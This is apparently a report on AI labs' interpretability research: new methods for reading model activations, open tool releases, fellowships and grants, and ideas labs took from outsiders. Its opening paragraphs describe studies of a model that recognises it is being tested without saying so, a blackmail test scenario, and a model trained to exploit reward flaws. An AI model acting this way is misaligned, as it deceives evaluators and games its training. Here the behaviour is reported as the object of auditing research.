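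The team also searched for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested but did not say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged it if any of the explanations referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The share of flagged responses rose when they steered the model towards believing it was being tested, and it fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. These results support using NLAs to compare tests, but they don't show how often the model actually suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, the explanations revealed suspicion less often than the model's own words did.

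The most direct comparison with SAEs used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in how AI companies reward their models. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. An AI agent had to investigate and discover that the model knew what it was exploiting. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention rewards. The team had also rewritten the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured NLAs.

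### Explanations that the verbaliser invents

NLA explanations often contain made-up claims. Given a text about Korean history, one explanation included a historical source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's subject were true more often than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several tokens. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

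They acknowledge that the verbaliser, being a complete language model, can infer things that the activation does not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a particular claim. They also admit that their first training step "deliberately leads the witness". In that step, the verbaliser learned Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be thinking as it read each text.

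This is a bigger problem for claims about the model's reasoning than for claims about its input. A researcher can check whether a text mentions a Korean king, but has no record to show whether the model suspected it was being tested. A good guesser would also get broad themes right, which weakens the advice to trust them. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the verbaliser started as a copy of the suspect model and may have produced the Oxford study from its own memory. That would still help an auditor, but it would not show that the activation contained the idea.

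Some of the sharpest criticism of NLAs came from within Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues point out that training the two halves of an NLA together lets the reconstructor adapt to details the verbaliser makes up. For example, the verbaliser might name a particular king whenever an activation concerns Korean court history, and the reconstructor could learn what the name signals. The score would not discourage this false detail because it would help the reconstructor. Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative that trains the reconstructor first and then keeps it fixed. They suspect that it makes up fewer details, but it recovers considerably less of the activation.

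### How widely Anthropic spreads its bets

The workspace paper has 16 authors and the NLA paper has 20. Seven people worked on both, so 29 took part, compared with six on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. Authorship doesn't show how much time each person spent, but this is a large effort for the field. Anthropic also continued its older work on SAEs, and included new research on them in its June *Circuits Updates* (2026).

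Outsiders can also test both methods. Anthropic released code for the J-lens and for training NLAs, along with trained NLAs for popular open models, and visitors to Neuronpedia can try both methods. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model. However, outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude's activations, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

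NLAs are arguably more nonstandard than the J-lens. Outside groups had already trained models to answer questions about activations, but mostly from examples with known answers. Learning from reconstruction alone was unusual in May 2026, especially on a model as large as Opus 4.6. It was also a departure for a team known for mechanistic work, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbaliser as a black box. The J-lens is closer to existing methods. It improves on the logit lens, and its directions form a dictionary with one entry per token. The team combines these directions sparsely, much as an SAE combines its features. The work's novelty lies in the claim that the small part of the activations captured this way has a special role, and in the use of a theory from neuroscience to test that claim.

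Hiring may explain some of this variety. Subhash Kantamneni, who co-wrote the earlier study critical of SAE probes, is one of the NLA paper's three lead authors. But commercial incentives would also favour both projects because, unlike weight-sparse training, the projects help Anthropic check its products before release.

Anthropic has therefore tried different ways of reading activations, but has varied its research questions less. Both teams studied finished models, reused Anthropic's earlier test cases, and asked what a model was representing at a particular moment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs cannot reveal the algorithms a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, or when the J-space forms during a model's initial training. Developmental interpretability and parameter decomposition try to answer questions like these, so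 someone who thinks labs neglect those approaches has little reason to change their mind because of either paper.

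## Interpretability tools released by labs

Anthropic published code for its two new methods, a practice Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also adopted. Along with papers, the labs have given outside researchers software, trained dictionaries of features, and whole models. The table lists four of these releases.

| Release | Lab | Date | Contents | Models covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | July 2024 | SAEs and one set of transcoders | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, a few layers of 27B |
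| circuit-tracer | Anthropic | May 2025 | Software for finding circuits | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at launch |
| Sparse models and circuits | OpenAI | November 2025 | Model weights, circuits, a viewer | OpenAI's own small Python models |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | SAEs, transcoders, multi-layer dictionaries | All five sizes of Gemma 3 |

Outsiders can try many of these tools on Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin leads at Decode Research. Visitors can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it most, and turn it up or down to see how the model's output changes, all without writing code.

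### Gemma Scope and its successor

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained and shared more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with over 30 million features in total, covering three places in every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. They wanted every layer because a circuit usually runs through many of them, and most earlier work on modern models had trained SAEs for only one. Training took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the saved activations took up about 20 pebibytes of disk space (roughly 22 million gigabytes). The team said they shared the SAEs because almost anyone can train a linear probe, but a full set of SAEs costs too much for most universities. They added that many of the SAEs for larger models were for proprietary models that outsiders could not study.

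Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025. It includes SAEs for every layer of both the base and chat versions of each model, whereas the first release had chat SAEs for only three layers of one model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes it as, to the team's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, with over a trillion trained parameters. The team also used a newer training technique to fix some flaws in the first release.

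Nine months earlier, the same team had announced that it would do less SAE research. It repeated this in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, but hoped that others would find the tools useful. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), attributes the release to a surge of outside work with SAEs. The lab was therefore spending heavily to support a method that it no longer expected to transform the field soon.

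### How to build and read an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model took to choose its next token on one prompt. Anthropic first used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 29 May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a software library that makes them for open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library while in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that researchers already had plenty of sparse autoencoders, but few had assembled features into circuits because the software was hard to use.

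The program first runs the model on the prompt and records which transcoder features are active at each token. It also records the transcoders' errors, the differences between their outputs and those of the real MLPs, so that the graph includes what the transcoders fail to capture.

Next, it holds the model's attention patterns fixed at the values they took on this prompt, together with the factors that rescale activations. The input to any feature is then just a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and errors, plus a constant. The contribution of an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

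Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of *s*, and wₛₜ measures how strongly the direction that *s* adds to the model affects the input of *t*. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 into an "Austin" feature. It contributes 2, so if the Austin feature's total input is 4, Texas provides half of it.

The program calculates these contributions backwards from the most likely next tokens. It uses the top ten, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. The full graph has too many connections to read, so the program deletes those with little influence on the prediction. The user decides how much influence to keep.

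The user still has to interpret what remains. She clicks on a node, reads the texts that most activate its feature, and names the feature. She then groups features with similar roles into a "supernode" and looks for chains that lead from the prompt to the answer. These chains are hypotheses, which she can test by changing the features and rerunning the model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might link Dallas directly to Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas. The graph contained a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin, which supports the second explanation. When the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland, they found California features in the same role.

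To test the hypothesis, they returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4, and raised the California features to ten times their original value. If the features represent the state, the model should then name California's capital, and it did. On a slightly reworded version of the prompt, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, while that of "Sacramento", which had not been among the top five answers, rose to 30%.

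This is good evidence that the features can determine which state's capital the model names, but the changes were extreme. Transcoder features are never negative in normal use, and ten times the usual activation may put the model in a condition it would never reach by itself. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on these features. Other researchers who traced the same behaviour also found direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both these paths and the intermediate step.

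Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, ran a different test, suppressing one step at a time. Without the "capital" features, the model output "Texas". Without the Texas features, it output "Albany", the capital of New York, which is still a state capital but for the wrong state. Lin considered this strong evidence for the proposed circuit, though not proof.

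### What outsiders learned about the method

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and 16 other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. They had reproduced many of Anthropic's original findings on small open models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had written its own library for attribution graphs, and Goodfire had built another for internal use.

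The review acknowledges several faults in the method. A graph explains only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general. The features can also misrepresent how the model works. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers. The transcoders may give the right outputs while breaking up the structure that produced them. In many graphs, the errors were so large that researchers could not trace the important circuits.

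Because the program freezes attention, an ordinary graph also cannot show why the model attended to one token rather than another. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University addressed this by adding features for attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that Neuronpedia now supports the extended graphs for a small Qwen model. They also added support for Meta researchers' transcoders, which keep only a set number of the most active features.

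Others have extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes images as well as text, using transcoders the researchers trained themselves. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) aims to reduce the manual work of grouping and naming features.

The usage figures are harder to interpret. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia about two weeks after the launch. By early August the total was a little over 7,000, so the pace had dropped sharply. Many of the first users were probably curious visitors trying an example or two. Lin also reported a record of 100,000 automated requests in a day, but that figure covers all of Neuronpedia.

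Released tools have also helped researchers find weaknesses in SAEs. The SAEs that performed worse than linear probes in Smith and colleagues' experiment came from Gemma Scope. The team worked at Google DeepMind and didn't need a public release, but the release let anyone who doubted the result run the same SAEs, which outsiders can't do when a lab keeps its SAEs private.

### Unusual projects that needed a release

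OpenAI's release differs because the method itself was nonstandard. Gao and colleagues shared every weight-sparse model from their experiments. The string-closing circuit comes from a model with 118 million parameters, most of them zero, and the other two circuits described in detail come from one with 475 million. The release also includes three dense models for comparison and two of the "bridge" models that connect a sparse model to a dense one.

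OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* is rougher than Google DeepMind's documentation, with a placeholder where the exact training settings should be. According to the same page, the model with the string-closing circuit is an older one, trained by a slightly different method from the paper's. The page lists a final version of each model and some training statistics, but no copies from earlier in training, so anyone who wanted to watch the circuits form would probably have to train a new model.

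Still, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could not have studied the individual weights of OpenAI's sparse model without this release. Before they automated the work, they examined random weights by hand and posted the results on a public website, Weightpedia. Few university groups would have trained a weight-sparse model just to try this, so the release made an unusual project affordable.

A smaller example is circuit-motifs, by Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences. His program searches attribution graphs for network motifs, small patterns of connections that biologists look for in systems such as gene networks. A lab invented the graphs, but Kenney took his question about them from another field. Lin and colleagues suggest that ideas borrowed from other fields are among the least likely to occur to AI agents doing interpretability research.

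Neither project shows that nonstandard work based on releases is common. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has listed 1,309 downloads in one month for OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. That is a respectable number for a model that can only write simple Python, but a download doesn't necessarily lead to research.

### Do shared tools make research more alike?

Lin wrote that the purpose of "onboarding others to a promising research direction" is to let them contribute to the science too. Someone worried about neglected methods might object that recruiting outsiders to a lab's own direction leaves fewer of them to try anything else.

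A tool release can put nonstandard methods at a disadvantage without making them any harder than before. A doctoral student choosing a project in 2026 who wants to study SAE features can download Google DeepMind's dictionaries, look up the features on Neuronpedia, and follow exercises from ARENA, a training course that planned to adopt Gemma Scope 2. If she wants to decompose a model's weights instead, she will have to build much more herself. She may choose SAEs even if she thinks the other method is more promising, because she has to publish before her funding runs out. Her paper then gives the next student another reason to use SAEs.

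Tools also come with recommendations that most users will accept. A transcoder can be built with or without a direct linear path from its input to its output. Lindsey and colleagues found that adding this path on GPT-2 helped the transcoder imitate the MLP but usually made the attribution graphs worse, while it had some overall advantage on a Llama model. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind called the direct path "strictly beneficial" and recommended it. Both findings could be right, since the models differ, but a student who downloads the recommended version won't have to consider the choice.

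Some of the money that could support alternatives also goes into these tools. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another library for attribution graphs and for training cross-layer transcoders. Anthropic introduced these transcoders, in which one feature can contribute to several later layers. The funders of *CLT-Forge* include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support AI safety research outside the labs. Their money may have been well spent, but it helped spread a lab's method.

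There is a reasonable case against the claim that frontier labs neglect nonstandard interpretability research. Neuronpedia accepts graphs made with other methods, and both Goodfire and EleutherAI have uploaded their own. Hanna and colleagues designed circuit-tracer so that researchers could add new kinds of dictionary and compare the resulting circuits. The joint review recommends several alternatives to attribution graphs, including tracing behaviour to training data and training sparser models from the start. Shared tools also save time. Four teams split the testing of eleven transcoder designs for the review, which would have taken any one of them much longer.

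The disagreement depends on what outsiders would have done without the tools, and nobody seems to have measured this. SAEs were already popular when Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, so many of its users would probably have worked on SAEs anyway, using worse ones. The releases may have influenced newcomers more, since they had not yet committed to a method.

Gemma Scope and circuit-tracer show that labs will spend heavily to help outside researchers, but these tools mainly help them do what lab teams were already doing. Both releases are therefore consistent with the claim that labs underinvest in nonstandard methods. OpenAI's sparse models are better evidence against the claim, because they let outsiders study a method that was nonstandard when it appeared.

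### What the labs keep private

All of these tools work on open models, which are smaller and less capable than the labs' best. Google DeepMind provides SAEs for Gemma but not for Gemini, its flagship. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, but *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) noted that the company still kept its most valuable intellectual property secret. Neuronpedia displays Anthropic's published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but visitors can't trace a new prompt through Haiku or change its features to test a circuit, because Anthropic has not released the model.

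Ordinary paid access to a frontier model returns only text, but an SAE has to be trained on the model's internal activations. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on activations from at least four billion tokens. Without a lab's help, outsiders cannot train an SAE, a transcoder or even a simple probe on Claude or GPT.

Labs have good reasons to keep weights private, since anyone with the weights can copy the product or remove its safeguards. But keeping them private limits what outsiders can discover. Lindsey and colleagues found that the mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Some behaviours that matter for safety, such as recognising a test, may be weak or absent in a model that outsiders can run on a single machine.

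The restriction is a bigger problem for nonstandard methods. Labs can easily try a new SAE on their own models because they already have the software and the staff. An outside group with a new way to decompose weights can show that it works on Gemma, but the group needs someone at a lab to test it on a frontier model. If nobody there is interested, the method will remain untested on the models that matter most, and labs may then cite the lack of results as a reason not to try it.

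## Fellowships, grants and investments for outside researchers

Even if none of a lab's staff want to work full-time on a new method, the lab can help develop it by paying or mentoring outside researchers. A lab that did no nonstandard interpretability research itself could therefore still be the reason that someone else did. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all supported outside researchers, but it is hard to find out how much of that support went to interpretability, let alone to nonstandard kinds of it.

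### The Anthropic Fellows Program

In December 2024, Anthropic announced a pilot programme for 10 to 15 fellows. They would work full-time on AI safety for six months with Anthropic mentors but would not be employees. The company had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and said that such collaborations had sped up progress on its safety priorities. It also wanted a wider range of perspectives in the field.

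The programme soon grew larger than the pilot. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and fellowships now last four months. The company planned new groups for May and July 2026, and is taking applications until 18 October for a group that starts in January 2027.

Anthropic's job posting for the 2026 groups offers fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that is about $127,000 per fellow, not much less than the $142,000 Timaeus started with. At those rates, 200 fellows would cost about $25 million. This is only a rough guide to Anthropic's spending, since earlier groups may have had different terms.

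Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. The projects must be empirical and fit Anthropic's research priorities. Research areas include mechanistic interpretability, AI control, model organisms and the welfare of AI models. Fellows mainly use open models and paid public APIs from Anthropic and other companies, so a fellowship does not usually let an outsider try a new method on Claude's activations.

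Over 80% of fellows had produced papers, according to the posting for the 2026 groups, and over 65% have published work, according to Anthropic's current page. The second figure may be lower because it includes people who finished recently, or because producing a paper is easier than publishing one.

### Which interpretability projects were nonstandard

Anthropic refers readers to its Alignment Science blog for a full list of fellows' projects, but the blog's index doesn't mark which posts came from fellows, so it can't be used to count them. Three interpretability projects can be traced to fellows through other evidence. This report classifies them as standard or nonstandard the same way it classifies the labs' own papers, based on what lab teams mostly published on when each method first appeared.

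The first is circuit-tracer, a tool for making attribution graphs, which two fellows released in May 2025. This was standard work. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which lists Anthropic's interpretability posts, shows that the company had published the method two months earlier and had been publishing on the feature dictionaries behind it since October 2023.

The second is a new kind of SAE, which Anthropic described in June 2026. An ordinary SAE produces a set of active features for every token. If 50 features are active at each of 500 tokens in a reply, a researcher has 25,000 activations to look through, many of them about grammar or individual word choices. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the model's activations over the whole reply and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average, so there is only one set of features to read.

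In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, whereas the averaged SAE had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which features described a passage more completely, it chose the averaged SAE's 77% of the time. Those features were worse for identifying one passage among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because they lose specific words. The averaged SAE is a sensible improvement to a method the labs had used for years, so it also counts as standard.

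The third is the replication of OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits, which is nonstandard because the method was nonstandard when OpenAI introduced it.

Two of the three projects are therefore standard and one is nonstandard, and the nonstandard one tested another lab's idea. Three projects are too few to estimate the proportion of nonstandard work among all fellows. The blog's index also lists work that could change the count, such as a December 2025 post about training language models to answer questions about their own activations. That post would be nonstandard for its date, but the index doesn't show whether a fellow wrote it.

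### OpenAI's fellowship and mentoring through MATS

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar programme in April, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priorities include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents, and serious misuse. Interpretability is not on the list, although the list ends with "among others". Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

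The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. OpenAI could hardly have arranged mentors, funding and a workspace in a few hours, so the report affected at most the timing of the announcement, even though that timing makes the fellowship look like a response to bad publicity.

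Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a wider trend towards fellowships, residencies and university partnerships. Staff from all three companies also mentor people through MATS, an independent nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers. The table compares the terms of the two company programmes with those in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. The amounts for OpenAI come from Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*.

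| | Anthropic | OpenAI | MATS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Four months | Nearly five months | Ten weeks |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month | $8,000 a month |

The first two columns may be similar because the same organisation, Constellation, supports both programmes. It manages applications for Anthropic's, answers applicants' questions about OpenAI's, and provides a workspace in Berkeley for both.

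MATS has produced at least one method that became important in the labs. Two of its fellows, Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, worked with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on transcoders. The three wanted to trace circuits through a model's MLPs, but an SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response to its input, and a circuit that includes them all is too large to understand. The obvious shortcuts don't separate what the MLP does on one input from what it does in general. A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP with something sparser.

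This paper is hard to classify because a transcoder could count as a variation on SAEs, which labs had already adopted, or as a new kind of method. It counts as standard only under a strict reading of the rule.

The paper is just as hard to credit to either a lab or outsiders alone, since two of its authors were fellows of an independent programme and the third worked at Google DeepMind.

Unlike Anthropic, MATS lists the papers from each group of fellows. The list for winter 2025 includes a paper on Diff Mining, a technique for working out what a developer fine-tuned a model to do. Someone could use these lists to sort several years of papers by method, but would then have to pick out the projects that had mentors from frontier labs.

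### Grants and investments

In 2023, OpenAI launched its largest known grant programme for alignment research, the $10 million *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Interpretability was one of the three research directions OpenAI described, and it gave an AI lie detector as an example of what such research might lead to.

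These grants gave researchers much more freedom than a fellowship does. OpenAI asked recipients for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public. But the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) put the acceptance rate below 2%. OpenAI may also have paid for less of the programme than the programme's name suggests, since a commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt's side.

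The AI Safety Fund also dates from late 2023. Its supporters include several philanthropists as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million.

The AI Safety Fund was a poor match for interpretability. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, it would pay only for research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art models, and outside researchers can examine the internals of few of those. The fund's later call for proposals, which closed in January 2025, concentrated on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. One result was a test of models' virology knowledge.

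The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which governments and companies fund jointly. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and Anthropic was one of its first supporters. In 2026 the institute announced another £12 million and the first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Anthropic's contribution does not appear in these announcements. Granted AI, a company that helps people find grants, lists interpretability as one of several subjects in the first round.

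Of these commitments, only Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was entirely for interpretability. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the company's April 2025 funding round but doesn't give the amount each invested. Menlo Ventures led the round, and its *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* describes Anthropic's stake as its first direct investment in another company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described mechanistic interpretability as "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable, in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*.

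| Programme | Date | Total from all sources | Labs' part | Share for interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 2023 | $10 million | OpenAI, perhaps half or less | Not stated |
| AI Safety Fund | Late 2023 | Over $10 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alignment Project | 2025–26 | £27 million (about $36 million) | £5.6 million from OpenAI, Anthropic's not stated | Not stated |
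| Goodfire's funding round | April 2025 | $50 million | Anthropic's not stated | All |

Adding up the third column would greatly exaggerate what labs have given, because other people provided much of the money. In 2023, the Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund together came to a little over $20 million. If Schmidt paid for half of the Fast Grants, the labs' part was at most about $15 million, and less if philanthropists paid for a substantial part of the AI Safety Fund. In one funding round in the second half of that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and its partners distributed $21.29 million. That money covered a wider field than technical safety research, so the comparison shows only that the labs' grants were roughly the size of one large philanthropic round.

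This comparison can't be made for interpretability alone, but the labs could easily change that by listing the recipients of their funding by subject. Open Philanthropy did so when it recommended $15.7 million for alignment research, and it named five recipients under interpretability.

Outside researchers may soon get government money too. Granted AI reports that DARPA and the US National Science Foundation announced a programme in June 2026 with interpretability as one of its three subjects. The agencies plan to give university projects between $750,000 and $3 million each for a year, so a single project could receive as much as 6 to 24 Anthropic fellows do.

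### Who chooses the research

The main reason to doubt that fellowships help nonstandard research is that mentors propose the projects. Suppose a physicist wants to study phase transitions during training. Anthropic would consider her, since it has accepted physicists and does not require experience in machine learning. But she would have to choose among projects proposed by Anthropic's staff. If none of the staff worked on training, she could try to persuade a mentor to change a project, or she could put her own idea aside for four months.

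The fellowship's length has a similar effect. Four months is enough to improve an SAE or repeat another team's experiments, but a new mathematical theory may take years to yield a publishable result. Projects must also be empirical, which excludes some of the theoretical work that the labs' critics consider most neglected.

Anthropic's fellowship programme is valuable, but it is not strong evidence that the company supports research outside its own agenda. Most newcomers arguably benefit from a supervisor's ideas, and doctoral students often begin in the same way. Mentors sometimes support unusual projects, such as the work on weight-sparse transformers, and a fellow who learns the basic skills on a conventional project may later do something stranger. Grants like OpenAI's, which leave the method to the recipient, would be better evidence if OpenAI had published what the recipients did.

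### Recruitment and dependence on the labs

Fellowships also help labs recruit. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined it full-time, and the posting for the 2026 cohorts describes suitable applicants as interested in doing so. Someone who might have started an independent group that questioned Anthropic's priorities may instead join the company. The programme also now extends beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, where Anthropic needs engineers for its commercial products.

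The same figure means up to 65% of past fellows did not join Anthropic, and the company says it has helped many of them find safety work elsewhere. Joining a lab also does not necessarily make a researcher more conventional, as Subhash Kantamneni's work on natural language autoencoders at Anthropic shows. Whether recruitment leaves outside groups short of people depends on how many fellows would have entered the field without the programme, which Anthropic's figures do not measure.

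A lab can also stop funding research when its plans change. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after launching the Fast Grants. Interpretability had been one of the main subjects of those grants but was not among the named priorities of the 2026 fellowship. A group that had hired staff with an OpenAI grant would have had to find another funder. Nonstandard methods are particularly vulnerable to such changes because they take longer to produce results.

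Philanthropists change their funding plans too, and Anthropic has expanded its programme rather than cutting it. A shared fund such as the Alignment Project also protects researchers if any one company changes its plans. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI provides only about a fifth of the fund's money and says its contribution will not affect which projects are chosen. The UK AI Security Institute oversees the selection.

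A lab can want independent research on a subject that its own staff also study, though some critics may see any payment to outsiders as an admission that labs are not doing the work themselves. OpenAI's Mia Glaese came close to such an admission when she said that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic employs a large interpretability team and pays fellows to work on the same subject, so its fellowships add to research it already does. It is harder to tell what OpenAI's money adds, because the announcements do not show which of the 60 projects use methods that its own researchers have not pursued.

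## Ideas that labs took up after outside groups

At least four methods that outside groups published later appeared in lab papers, as one would expect if labs are slow to adopt unusual methods but not unwilling. The four methods are sparse autoencoders (SAEs); transcoders; gradient routing, which confines part of a model's knowledge to chosen weights; and LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Anthropic took up all four, and Google DeepMind also took up SAEs. In two cases, though, the outside groups had started from an idea of Anthropic's.

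### Sparse autoencoders

In September 2022, Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which used very small networks to study superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The paper suggested dealing with superposition by training models without it, by using dictionary learning to recover the hidden features afterwards, or by combining the two.

Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried a very simple kind of dictionary learning at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes how they made artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained an SAE to reconstruct them. To their slight surprise, the SAE recovered the original features. Their results on a small language model were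 unclear, and they warned that the method might take more compute than training the model. Eric Ho of Goodfire has credited Sharkey's group at Apollo Research with pioneering SAEs for language models, but Sharkey did this early work at Conjecture, before he co-founded Apollo.

The Conjecture team had little time for the project over the next few months, according to *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (April 2023), but other outsiders continued it. Logan Smith found features in a six-layer model, including one that detected dollar signs in mathematical notation. Hoagy Cunningham used OpenAI's technique of having one language model explain parts of another, and found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons. In September 2023, Cunningham, Sharkey and three colleagues published a full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language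 Models*.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) on 4 October. The team studied a model with only one layer and 512 neurons, but they trained their SAEs on eight billion samples of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They analysed individual features in detail and developed a way to revive features that had stopped responding. Google DeepMind's team published a progress update in April 2024, which linked to Conjecture's report.

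Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's team "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", since Anthropic had explored it as only one of several options. Bricken and colleagues described Cunningham's research as a parallel investigation motivated by *Toy Models*.

One of Anthropic's other options was to train models whose neurons were rarely active, in the hope that each neuron would have one meaning. Bricken and colleagues explain why this failed with an example. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token after four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D. Each input has a different correct answer. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model is always right about A and has to guess among three answers the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns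 on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two answers, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition. (OpenAI's later sparse models mainly restricted weights instead of activations.)

Before it turned to language models, Anthropic had also tried dictionary learning on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, though it did not describe those experiments until January 2024. The lab therefore did not ignore the problem during the ten months between Conjecture's report and *Towards Monosemanticity*.

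### Transcoders

Publication dates alone suggest a similar delay for transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. In June 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) introduced a way to trace circuits with them. Anthropic used transcoder features for the attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025.

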